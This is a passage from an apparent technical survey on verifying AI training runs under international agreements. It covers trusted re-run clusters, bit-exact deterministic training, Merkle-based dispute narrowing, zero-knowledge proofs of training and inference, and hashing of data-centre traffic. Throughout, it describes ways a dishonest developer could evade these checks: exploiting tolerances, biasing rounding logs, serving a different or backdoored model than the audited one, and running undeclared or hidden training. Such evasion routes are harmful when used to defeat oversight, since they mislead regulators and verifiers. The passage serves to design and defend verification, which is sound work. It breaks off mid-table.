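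Each restriction also makes work harder for honest developers. A new kind of optimizer might not fit the required form, and the usual rates of improvement are only approximate. Some developers might have to submit two versions of their code, one that is easy to check and one that runs at full speed. According to the report, nobody knows which restrictions would be enough, and researchers have tested these methods in only a few experiments.

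### What the verifier can learn

To re-run a segment, the trusted cluster needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes dividing control of the cluster. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so that it can trust the results. The developer controls what leaves the building. It can block cables and radio signals, supervise the operators and check that nobody carries out a storage device.

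If the cluster reports only a pass or a fail, each test reveals one bit. 3,200 tests would reveal no more than 400 bytes, compared with 810 GB for the weights of the 405-billion-parameter model. But a few bits can reveal a smaller secret. The configuration file in the first section had 200 million possible versions, and a verifier that could choose its questions freely would need only 28 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one.

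The developer will therefore want to see the tests beforehand, although this makes them easier to cheat and conflicts with Shavit's idea of keeping them secret. One compromise is for the developer and verifier to agree on limits instead of the exact tests. For example, a program could let the verifier run the model but not read individual weights. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices.

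Trusted execution environments on the chips could do some of this without a separate cluster. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined by running confidential safety evaluations. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that skilled attackers could break existing environments.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests ways to avoid handling the secret files. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can send out text but not the much larger gradients needed for training across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code or weights. The developer reveals less this way, but the verifier can conclude only that the chips didn't take part in a large distributed training run. It can't determine what data the developer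 used for the models it has declared.

Some commitments can be opened with much simpler equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how an employee could read the declared training code on an isolated computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash of the code, to check that it matches what the developer declared elsewhere. The employee can then privately tell the verifier whether it is the code they worked on. A developer could still deceive the verifier by choosing loyal employees or by letting each of them see only part of the project. But large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and the developer would have to be sure of everyone who knew enough to notice the deception.

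## 2024 to 2026: making a re-run match the committed bits

Jia and colleagues allowed a tolerance because even an honest re-run usually gives slightly different weights. Since 2024, several groups have tried to remove the difference instead. If an honest re-run reproduces every bit, the verifier only needs to compare hashes.

### Why the order of addition matters

Neural network programs store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after nearly every operation. In a common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504 and the next one below it is 65,472, with nothing in between. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in this format:

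(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 should be −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. A GPU divides each sum among many parallel threads and adds their partial results. Different GPU models divide the work differently, and in some programs the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Badash and colleagues found that the same sum of four products came to 0.0020 on NVIDIA's A100 and 0 on its L40S.

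If two honest runs differ in the last bit of one weight after the first step, their hashes differ. The next step starts from different weights, so the difference spreads. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software, seed and deterministic library settings. Each type of GPU reproduced its own results, but the final weights differed between types. They were 1.1 apart on average, compared with 133 when the order of the data changed. A verifier with only the hashes could not have known how small the difference was.

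### Accepting a distance or enforcing identical bits

If the verifier accepts small differences between the re-run and the committed values, the developer can train as usual. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. They first run the declared job on several kinds of GPU to measure how much honest gradients differ, then reject any segment whose gradients differ by more than that. In a test on a language model, verification added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the preliminary measurements. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each operation.

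However, a dishonest developer can also use the tolerance. Su and colleagues aim to catch only deviations that push the gradients outside the honest range. None of the attacks they tried within that range succeeded, but others might. The check can also reject honest developers. When Su and colleagues reused a range for other datasets and GPUs, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055% and reached 1.1% in the worst case. If these rates apply to each checked segment, 100 checks would reject an honest developer about 5% of the time at the average rate and 67% of the time at the worst.

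Enforcing identical bits avoids both problems. A re-run of honestly reported training always matches, so a dishonest developer can't hide even one changed bit. The developer can also store only the hashes of most checkpoints, because a re-run can restore the checkpoints, but it has to change how it trains.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects the company cheated. The client asks an auditor to repeat the training, possibly on a different type of GPU. The company and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last digits of a 64-bit number, so rounding nearly always removes them.

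It fails when the exact result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because the trainer may then round down and the auditor up. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the decision. Rounding to whole numbers shows how this works:

```
                       trainer   auditor   recorded   both use
near the halfway point  2.4999    2.5001     down         2
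near a whole number     2.0001    1.9999     ignore       2
```

Without the record, the auditor would have rounded 2.5001 to 3. In the other case, the trainer rounded 2.0001 down to 2, but an auditor that also rounded down would turn 1.9999 into 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the unrounded value is far enough from the rounded one, and otherwise writes "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Trainer and auditor got identical 32-bit weights with every pairing of the three GPU types. Rounding without the recorded decisions was not enough. The storage and time per training step were:

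```
                              ResNet-50     GPT-2
rounding log                   91–96 MB    18–20 MB
step without rounding or log       24 s         8 s
trainer's step                     28 s        11 s
auditor's step                     31 s      13.5 s
```

GPT-2's log is much smaller than its weights, which take up 468 MB at 4 bytes each. But ResNet-50's weights take up only 92 MB, so logging each step takes about as much space as saving the whole model. The logs for that run's roughly 78,000 steps would total about 7 TB. The auditor needed only around 25 of the about 456 million decisions recorded per step, but Srivastava and colleagues could not predict which ones.

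A dishonest trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use can also abuse the log by choosing the rounding direction wherever the auditor's value is close to halfway. With n such cases, it can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this is enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because all these models follow the declared data and settings. They leave the question open, though, and 25 cases per step would add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run. Their published procedure also has the auditor follow a recorded direction without checking that its own value is close to halfway, so an auditor should add that check.

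The method also exposes all the data and weights to the auditor, and the experiments did not cover training spread over several GPUs. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that rounding errors may not stay within the extra digits, and that developers usually want to train with fewer bits. They also consider the logs too large, but they understate this problem by quoting the 18 MB as if it were for a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters.

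### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the auditor's final hash doesn't match the trainer's, a judge has to settle the dispute but lacks the resources to repeat the training. Srivastava and colleagues have both sides put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree and then search for the point where their runs diverged. The two sides agree on the start of the run but not the end, so they compare hashes from the middle. If those match, they search the later half, and otherwise the earlier half. They keep halving until a single interval is left. Both sides agree on the weights at its start but not at its end, so at least one of them computed it incorrectly, and the judge can repeat just that interval. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

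For a run of one million steps with a hash after every step, this takes 20 rounds, because 2¹⁹ is only 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. But hashing after every step is slow. According to Arun and colleagues, hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes around 15 seconds on one computer, so a million hashes would take almost 174 days.

Arun and colleagues save this work by comparing many hashes in each round. With 100 hashes per round, a million steps need only three rounds:

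1. During training, each side saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. The sides compare the 100 hashes and find the first one that differs.
2. Each side repeats the 10,000 steps before that checkpoint and hashes its state every 100 steps. Comparing these hashes narrows the dispute to 100 steps.
3. Each side repeats those 100 steps and hashes its state after each one, which identifies the disputed step.

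Each side repeats at most 10,100 steps, or 1.01% of the training, and sends about 300 hashes totaling less than 10 kilobytes. It also has to store 100 checkpoints. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weights alone in those checkpoints take up about 3.2 TB at 4 bytes per weight.

### A referee that repeats one operation

Even one step of a large model can be too much for a referee to re-run. Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, therefore continues the search within the step. It is designed for a client that gives the same job to two or more companies and asks a referee with little computing power to settle any disagreement.

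A training step runs many operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions, in a fixed order. For the disputed step, each company lists all the operations with the hashes of their inputs and outputs. A Merkle root over this list serves as the hash of the checkpoint, so a company can't invent a different list after the dispute begins. The referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ.

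The one-weight network from the earlier sections can illustrate this. The weight is 20 and the batch is 10 and 70:

```
operation                   company A   company B
add the two numbers             80          80
halve the sum                   40          48
move the weight halfway         30          34
```

The companies agree that the sum is 80 but disagree on what half of it is. The referee halves 80, gets 40 and rejects company B's result. It doesn't have to check the last line, where B correctly moved the weight halfway from 20 to 48.

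If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee uses a Merkle path to check it against the starting checkpoint, or compares it with the output of the earlier operation that produced it. The referee needs to run the operation only if the companies agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

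The referee finds the correct result if at least one company is honest, but it may accept a false one if all of them are dishonest. A regulator therefore still needs somebody independent to repeat the training, or at least the segments under examination. Shavit's trusted cluster could do this. The procedure would then help the verifier convince a court or a third state, which could check a disputed result without repeating the training or receiving the whole model.

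All this requires honest parties to get the same bits on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of reproducible operations, called RepOps, that fixes the order of addition. GPUs can calculate the entries of a matrix product in any order and in parallel, but every GPU has to add up the terms of each entry in the same order. Training a model of about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 and 374% longer on an older GPU with less memory. The 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers and on a single GPU.

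Badash and colleagues leave the developer's GPU programs unchanged and simulate them on a CPU. They fed carefully chosen numbers to the matrix units of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs to find out in what order the units add, how many digits they keep and when they round. Their simulator matched the GPUs' results bit for bit in all their tests, including multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. It covers only matrix multiplication, so the developer's software still has to use a fixed order of operations for everything else. A CPU is much too slow to repeat a whole training run, but a referee could use the simulator to check a single disputed multiplication.

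### What identical bits cost

Training costs much less extra if the re-run has to match only on the same kind of machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs:

```
length of text    ordinary step   deterministic step   extra time
2,048 tokens         531.8 ms          540.3 ms            1.6%
4,096 tokens         999.1 ms        1,038.0 ms            3.9%
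8,192 tokens       1,129.9 ms        1,222.0 ms            8.2%
```

Most of the extra time comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. When the GPU computes attention's gradients, many of its processors add to the same totals, and the deterministic version makes them do so one at a time. Longer texts require more of this work.

Newer programs reduce the delay. *DASH* (2026) reports a schedule that makes this part of deterministic training up to 1.28 times as fast, and describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry. According to *FoldAttention* (2026), two widely used attention programs take 24% and 19% longer to calculate gradients in their deterministic modes. FoldAttention's own program brought the time for a complete deterministic training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama to within 0.5% of the ordinary time.

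In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' test, each GPU stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest as needed. Combining the gradients in a fixed order added practically no overhead. The difficult case is tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs split each layer's matrices and add up their partial results. For messages above 128 MB, the usual fast method did not give repeatable sums. Two other methods did, but they reduced communication bandwidth by 64% and 89%. Training would slow down much less than that, because GPUs can calculate while they communicate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the better of the two methods could add 6 to 10% to the time each training step takes, but they have not measured this. They propose writing a special program for this kind of addition.

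Donaghy and colleagues, who work for the same company as most of Verde's designers, extended RepOps to many GPUs and other kinds of hardware. They trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Without hashing, their program was 5.2 times slower than an ordinary one on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times slower on eight. Hashing after every step, as they did in the actual run, raised the slowdown on 48 GPUs to about 6.7 times. The training took 27.8 days. At its measured speed, the ordinary program would have taken about four.

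Doing most multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers kept the delay from growing further. A version with 16-bit numbers was 12 times slower than the ordinary program on eight GPUs. Communication also became a problem as the cluster grew. Adding up gradients in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as usual across two machines and 3.54 times as long across six, partly because the method of pairing machines works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

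In return, anyone can repeat a training step on a single computer with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor. The program does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another and adds the results in the original order. At the measured speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. They had to restart training several times and checked the restarts by comparing hashes of the repeated steps. These are the developer's own results.

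A large developer would probably accept a few percent of extra time but not a fivefold slowdown. It would then have to give the verifier a trusted cluster with the same GPUs and software, and the order in which the original cluster combined its results. This could be difficult for an old model, because the verifier would need working GPUs of a discontinued type or a simulator like that of Badash and colleagues.

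It is also unclear how much determinism adds to the cost of the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a $100 million training run, but they base this on percentages measured on eight GPUs. Even Donaghy and colleagues used only 48, whereas Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama on 16,384.

### What an exact match establishes

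An exact match shows that the declared code, run on the declared data from one committed checkpoint, produces the next committed checkpoint. If the verifier re-runs only some segments, the match shows this only for those segments.

Donaghy and colleagues go further and write that matching bits guarantee a model "was trained exactly as declared". But the verifier still has to examine the code and the origin of the data. Code that copies finished weights out of the training data, the trick described in the previous section, would also produce matching bits, and so would a run on a purchased copy of the pirated novel.

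A mismatch is more informative than with ordinary training, since rounding can no longer explain it. It could still have an innocent cause, such as a different driver version or a memory error on one of the developer's GPUs. Repeating the segment on a second machine and narrowing the dispute to one operation should usually reveal such errors.

The match also doesn't show when or where the original run took place, because a deterministic calculation gives the same bits whenever and wherever it runs. A developer could train a model in a secret data centre and claim that it used its inspected chips, while those chips trained a forbidden model. The re-run would still match in every bit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates checking that a developer produced its declared models as claimed from checking that its known data centres did no undeclared work and that it has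 no hidden ones.

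## 2023 to 2026: proving facts about committed files without opening them

A re-run convinces a verifier only if someone the verifier trusts can run the developer's code on the developer's secret data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that requirement, because it proves that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The developer computes the proof on its own machines, and the verifier needs only the proof and the published commitments.

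### What the proof states

Suppose a developer has published a commitment C₁ to its dataset and a commitment C₂ to its final weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training then states that there are data D, weights W and nonces r₁ and r₂ such that

C₁ = H(r₁, D), C₂ = H(r₂, W) and W = Train(D),

where Train is the declared procedure with its settings, seed and starting weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to XGBoost, a method that builds models from decision trees, requires three properties. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know data and a model that fit the statement. And the proof leaks nothing about them beyond the commitments. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, also ask that the proof be short and quick to check, so that people without the developer's computing power can verify it.

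The proof does not establish when the developer chose the data, so the developer still has to commit to the data before training, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol. Otherwise, the developer could train on the toy batch (10, 70) and give a valid proof for the substitute batch (35, 45).

The verifier also has to know which training procedure the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and weights but not the procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

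### One training step as equations

Take a model with a single weight w that multiplies its input x by w to predict an answer. The training example has the input 2 and the correct answer y = 6. The weight is 5, so the model predicts 10. The training rule subtracts a quarter of the gradient from the weight. The developer can write the whole step as four equations:

```
prediction      p = w · x       10 = 5 · 2
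error           e = p − y        4 = 10 − 6
gradient        g = e · x        8 = 4 · 2
new weight    4w′ = 4w − g      12 = 20 − 8
```

The new weight is 3, which gives the correct answer. The equations on the left are public, and the seven numbers stay secret. A real network uses similar equations, but far more of them, because they have to cover the prediction, the gradients and the optimizer.

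Now suppose the developer claims that this step led to a weight of 4. The last equation fails, since 16 is not 12. But if the developer also pretends that the correct answer was 8, the error becomes 2, the gradient becomes 4, and all four equations hold. These equations alone prove only that some example leads from one weight to another. The developer therefore has to add equations for the hash function, which show that the example and the weights match the published commitments. An answer of 8 would fail this check because it would give a different hash.

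A program can easily fail to link the claim being proved to the model's weights. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured several proof systems, including a refactored release of zkLLM, which proves the output of language models. That release did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone altered the weights.

The number of equations a proof needs depends on the hash function. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one run of SHA-256's inner function takes about 7,500 equations, so a Merkle path with 30 levels would take at least 225,000. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, the whole path takes about 1,500. A developer that expects to prove facts about its files later should probably publish a second root computed with a hash function of this kind.

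### How a verifier checks a long sum

The verifier can't check every equation, because there are too many and doing so would reveal the secret numbers. Most systems for large models instead use sumcheck, a method from the early 1990s. Each number in a matrix product is a long sum, and sumcheck lets the developer prove the total in a few rounds.

Suppose the sum has four secret terms, 3, 5, 4 and 8, and the developer claims that they add up to 20. It finds a formula that gives these terms when a and b are 0 or 1,

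f(a, b) = 3 + a + 2b + 2ab,

and commits to it. Then the two sides proceed as follows:

1. The developer adds up the formula for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 8 + 4a. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 8 + 12 = 20, as claimed. It then picks a random value, say a = 7, for which the result is 36.
2. The developer sends the formula for a = 7, which is 10 + 16b. The verifier gets 10 + 26 = 36, as it should, and picks b = 5, which gives 90.
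3. The developer opens the commitment at a = 7 and b = 5. The formula gives 3 + 7 + 10 + 70 = 90, so the verifier accepts.

A developer that falsely claimed a total of 21 would have to send a line different from the correct one in the first round. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the developer starts the second round with another false claim. The verifier in this example chose from small numbers, but many real systems use numbers about 256 bits long, which makes it practically impossible to pick that point by chance. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms need about 30 rounds.

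This requires a commitment that the developer can open at any point of the formula, including points such as (7, 5) that don't correspond to any original term. The developer also has to mask its messages with random values, because a message such as 8 + 4a would otherwise reveal something about the terms.

Functions such as exponentials take many equations to express. Instead, the two sides agree on a table of each function's inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. A 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values, so one table can list them all.

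### The fixed-point problem

Sumcheck works with whole numbers modulo a large prime, which add up to the same result in any order, unlike a GPU's rounded floating-point numbers. So developers of proof systems usually convert the model to fixed-point numbers. At a scale of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.75 becomes 750.

The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs ran. The numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from the previous section always add up to 1 in fixed-point arithmetic, whereas a GPU can get 0. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider such differences acceptable for a single answer from a model, but not for training, where the verifier wants to know what the GPUs calculated. Over a whole training run, the fixed-point version would almost certainly produce weights with a different hash from that of the weights the developer uses.

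A developer could train in fixed-point arithmetic, but it is unclear whether large models trained this way would perform as well. Liang and colleagues convert the finished weights and prove facts about the converted copy, so the verifier also needs evidence that the copy comes from the model in use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead write the GPU's rounding rules as equations, which takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

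### Systems and their costs

The table shows the main systems since 2023. The proving times for Kaizen, ZkAudit and VeriLoRA are for one training step.

```
system            model                   proving    proof       checking
Garg et al. 2023  1,000 parameters        10 min     350 MB      30 s
Kaizen 2024       10 million              15 min     1.63 MB     0.13 s
ZkAudit 2024      3.5 million             5.5 min    9 kB        0.006 s
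VeriLoRA 2026     13 billion (adapter)    5.5 min    no figure   47 s
zkLLMPoT 2026     1.1–1.5 billion (loss)  41–59 s    17–20 MiB   under 0.5 s
```

The measurements come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The figures for Garg and colleagues and for ZkAudit come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues. Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Committing to the files took another hour.

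Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, presented Kaizen and tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier, with 16 pictures per step. After each step, the developer also proves that the proof for the previous steps was valid. The final proof therefore covers the whole run, and the proof's size and checking time don't depend on the number of steps. The developer's work still increases with each step, and at 15 minutes per step, the 78,000 steps of Jia and colleagues' classifiers would take about 2.2 years to prove.

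VeriLoRA handles much larger models because it covers only fine-tuning with small adapters, which are added weights that change while the original ones stay fixed. Its designers put the work of proving a training step at about 1,000 times that of running it. Xia and colleagues measured a ratio of 5,000 to 11,100 for a model with 7 billion parameters, depending on the length of the text. The proof for 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens also needed 56 GB of memory, more than the smaller of their two types of GPU had. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but according to Xia and colleagues it doesn't give the size of the model.

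*zkLLMPoT: Efficient Zero Knowledge Proof of Training* describes a proof of how well a finished model predicts certain texts. Despite the paper's title, this does not prove that training took place. The auditor first decides what to measure and which values are acceptable, then the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. In an earlier study, further training on biomedical papers lowered one model's loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof could confirm a difference of this size, but it would not show which papers the developer used or where the developer got them.

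The times for zkLLMPoT are also estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of the calculation separately on made-up numbers and added up the times, which gave 131 seconds for a 512-token text and a model with 13 billion parameters.

Choi and colleagues' memorisation test needs only losses at committed checkpoints, so a proof of this kind could in principle replace the verifier's access to the weights. For their GPT-2 run, the test would cover about 350 million tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate 15.7 seconds per 512 tokens for a similarly sized model, so the proofs would take one GPU about 125 days, or 100 GPUs a little over a day. The method would have to be extended to hide the texts from the auditor, who currently sees them, because here they are the developer's secret training data.

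### From the audited model to the served answer

A developer could have one model audited and serve customers a different one. To rule this out, the developer can prove that an answer came from the weights behind the audited commitment. This is easier than proving training because it involves no gradients, but a full proof is still slow. zkLLM took 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 2.6 tokens per second. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Xia and colleagues include this figure in their comparison but note that it comes from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

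*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the client checks only a small random part of the calculation. The server puts the output of every neuron into a Merkle tree. The client picks a neuron in the last layer, and the server opens its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it. The client checks that these values are consistent with the audited model's weights. It then picks one of the feeding neurons at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

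For example, the small network from an earlier section computes 2 · max(0, 3x) + 5 · max(0, 4x). For x = 1, the hidden neurons give 3 and 4, and the output is 26. A server that uses another model and answers 10 can pass the first check only by misreporting a hidden neuron, for example by claiming that the second gave 0.8, since 2 · 3 + 5 · 0.8 = 10. The client then checks one of the two hidden neurons at random. The first passes, but the second should have given 4, so the client catches the server half the time. If the server does this for ten answers, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being caught.

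Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random anywhere in the network. But in their experiments, models usually differed only in the later layers, so most random checks would have passed. Following a path from the output avoids this problem.

Their method takes milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes, but it gives up secrecy because each check reveals some weights and intermediate values. Its security rests on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B rather than on a mathematical proof. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values, and none worked. The formal guarantee applies only when a server uses a model that behaves substantially differently from the audited one. It might well not cover a copy of the audited model with a backdoor that rarely triggers.

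Full proofs are also open to an attack, described by Xia and colleagues, in which a provider chooses weights that make a large network equivalent to a much smaller one. The network has the declared number of parameters and the proofs are valid, but the provider can answer queries with far less computation. This matters if a regulator wants to use such proofs to work out what a company's chips were doing.

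### 500,000 times or a few percent

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, as quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, puts the overhead of proving a training run in zero knowledge at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead 45 to 100 times lower for VeriLoRA, but the proof would still cost at least $500 billion.

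Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that this is what existing methods cost. They argue that a developer could get by with 2 to 10% extra if it hashed its calculations during training and later proved only a random sample of them:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its specification, data and starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer and link them in a chain.
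3. The auditor signs the end of a section of the chain. The developer can't change that section afterwards, and only then does the auditor reveal which steps and which numbers it has chosen.
4. The developer repeats the chosen steps on its own GPUs. It then proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers match the roots and follow from their inputs according to the specification.

The specification stays secret because the program that checks the proof is the same for every model. The proofs could also include a running total of computation, with each proof showing that the total after the next step is still below a declared limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and regulators currently have to rely on developers' reports. A running total would cover only the steps in the chain, so it would not include a second run that the developer never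 declared.

Nearly all of the saving comes from proving fewer entries. Suppose a matrix product has 8,192 × 16,384 entries, about 134 million, and the auditor picks 4,605 of them, or one in 29,000. Writing the rounding rules directly as equations, instead of simulating them in software, reduces the work by another factor of about 11, for a total factor of some 320,000. The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, since one is for a proof of the whole calculation and the other is for a spot check.

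If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, it misses them all 63% of the time. To catch false entries, the auditor must also have picked a step that contains them, so Berghoff's formula applies here too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues refer to a theorem by which a verifier can check a proof by reading a few random places in it, but only if the prover first rewrites the proof in a redundant form, so that any error shows up in many places. In this design the developer hashes its ordinary intermediate results, where an error can stay in one place.

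The estimate of 2 to 10% covers only the extra work during training. Most of that work comes from making training deterministic, and it was measured on a much smaller model. Hashing is supposed to add 0.5 to 1.5%, but this assumes a better program than the one tested, which added 1.6 to 3.3%. With the tested program, the total would be closer to 3 to 12%. Making the proofs would add an estimated fraction of a percent of the training budget. For comparison, Xia and colleagues cite a working system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and re-runs samples of them in protected hardware. It slowed training by 11 to 36%.

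Nobody has built the design as a whole, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that their target values are "not yet measured". So far, it covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. That excludes many leading models, which use only some of their weights for each token and undergo further training with reinforcement learning. It also excludes training across several data centres. The design depends on outside observation of network traffic, because a developer could otherwise compute a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

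Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider proving the gradient calculation the riskiest, and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million or more parameters. Kaizen did so for 10 million, so they presumably mean a proof that follows the GPU's own arithmetic. Their three-year estimate for a prototype depends on solving this problem and is probably optimistic.

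### Lawful, safe and honestly labelled data

In the one-weight example, the developer's dataset gave 6 as the correct answer. If the real answer was 8, the proof that the weight moved from 5 to 3 would still be valid. It would also be valid if the dataset included a stolen novel, or pathogen protocols in a folder named "cooking". The commitment fixes the files and the proof shows that the model was trained on them, but neither shows what the files contain or how the developer got them.

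A developer can prove some facts about the contents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed documents and proving that it flags less than an agreed share of them. The result is only as reliable as the classifier, and a developer that knows the classifier can reword documents until they pass. A developer could also prove that every document appears on a list of approved texts, but somebody would have to compile the list and check the rights to each text. Liang and colleagues warn that their own certificate does not guarantee a model's safety or provenance.

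Secrecy makes this harder because a verifier that receives only proofs learns nothing beyond the answers to its questions. An inspector who reads the dataset may also notice something that nobody thought to ask about.

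## June 2026: hashing what enters and leaves a data centre

A developer can open all its commitments truthfully and still have trained a model it never mentioned. Suppose it uses 6,000 of its 10,000 chips for a declared training run and the other 4,000 for a second run on forbidden data, and publishes hashes only for the first. Every hash opens correctly and every re-run matches, because they all concern the first run. To rule out the second, the verifier needs evidence that the developer doesn't produce itself. Shavit's chip snapshots would be one source. Cankaya and colleagues propose another, a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre.

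### Second runs, hidden sites and invented records

The second run in this example takes place on machines the verifier knows about. A developer could also train at a site it has never declared, or hide what its chips were doing by handing over a record of a computation that never happened. Each case needs a different check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the system is only about as strong as its weakest check, since a developer will cheat where it is least likely to be caught.

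Equipment in a known data centre can't reveal a hidden one. To find hidden sites, the verifier could track AI chips from manufacture to destruction and check the locations of a random sample. Satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers might also help, though AI may reduce the number of people a secret project needs, and so the number who could report it.

Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover secret data centres. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of a later paper by Cankaya, objected that the proposal fails if a government can build data centres in secret. Cankaya agreed and said the solutions seemed more political than technical.

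### Where the device sits

Data usually arrive at a data centre encrypted. A gateway decrypts them, and an internal network passes them on to the servers. Cankaya and colleagues would put their device between the gateway and the internal network, so that all traffic in both directions must pass through it. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted data and the operator keeps the keys for later checks.

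Networks send data in packets, each with a header that contains delivery information and a payload that contains the content. The device hashes the payloads. It also overwrites the parts of the header that a sender could choose freely with random numbers from the coin-flip protocol described earlier, and sends packets on at fixed times. This makes it harder to pass information out in a form that the hashes don't cover. For the same reason, the design requires that the building have no other connection to the outside, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure. If re-runs have to tolerate small differences, the model's answers could also carry some hidden information, so bit-exact determinism is useful here too.

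The device is meant to prevent the operator from taking the results of undeclared work out unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues mainly have in mind data centres that answer customers' questions, where prompts and answers cross the boundary all the time. In a training run, the data come in at the beginning and the weights leave at the end, and the weeks of calculation in between may involve little outside traffic. The hashes could still show when the weights left. Copying the 810 GB of the earlier 405-billion-parameter model over a typical link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 65 seconds, and the operator would have to explain the hashes from that period.

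### From a hash back to the traffic

The procedure for one group of packets goes like this:

1. The device collects a fixed number of packets, say 150, and computes one hash.
2. It sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. A splitter, a passive part that divides the light, gives the operator a copy. Both sides record when the hash arrived.
3. The operator stores the data and notes which prompts and answers the 150 packets belonged to.
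4. Later, the verifier picks a hash at random and demands the data behind it.
5. The operator enters the data into a trusted cluster, which re-runs the model on the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the one the verifier received.

Suppose each packet contains one token, and the model gives an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The operator's notes would then look like this:

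```
first hash     answer 1, tokens 1–120     answer 2, tokens 1–30
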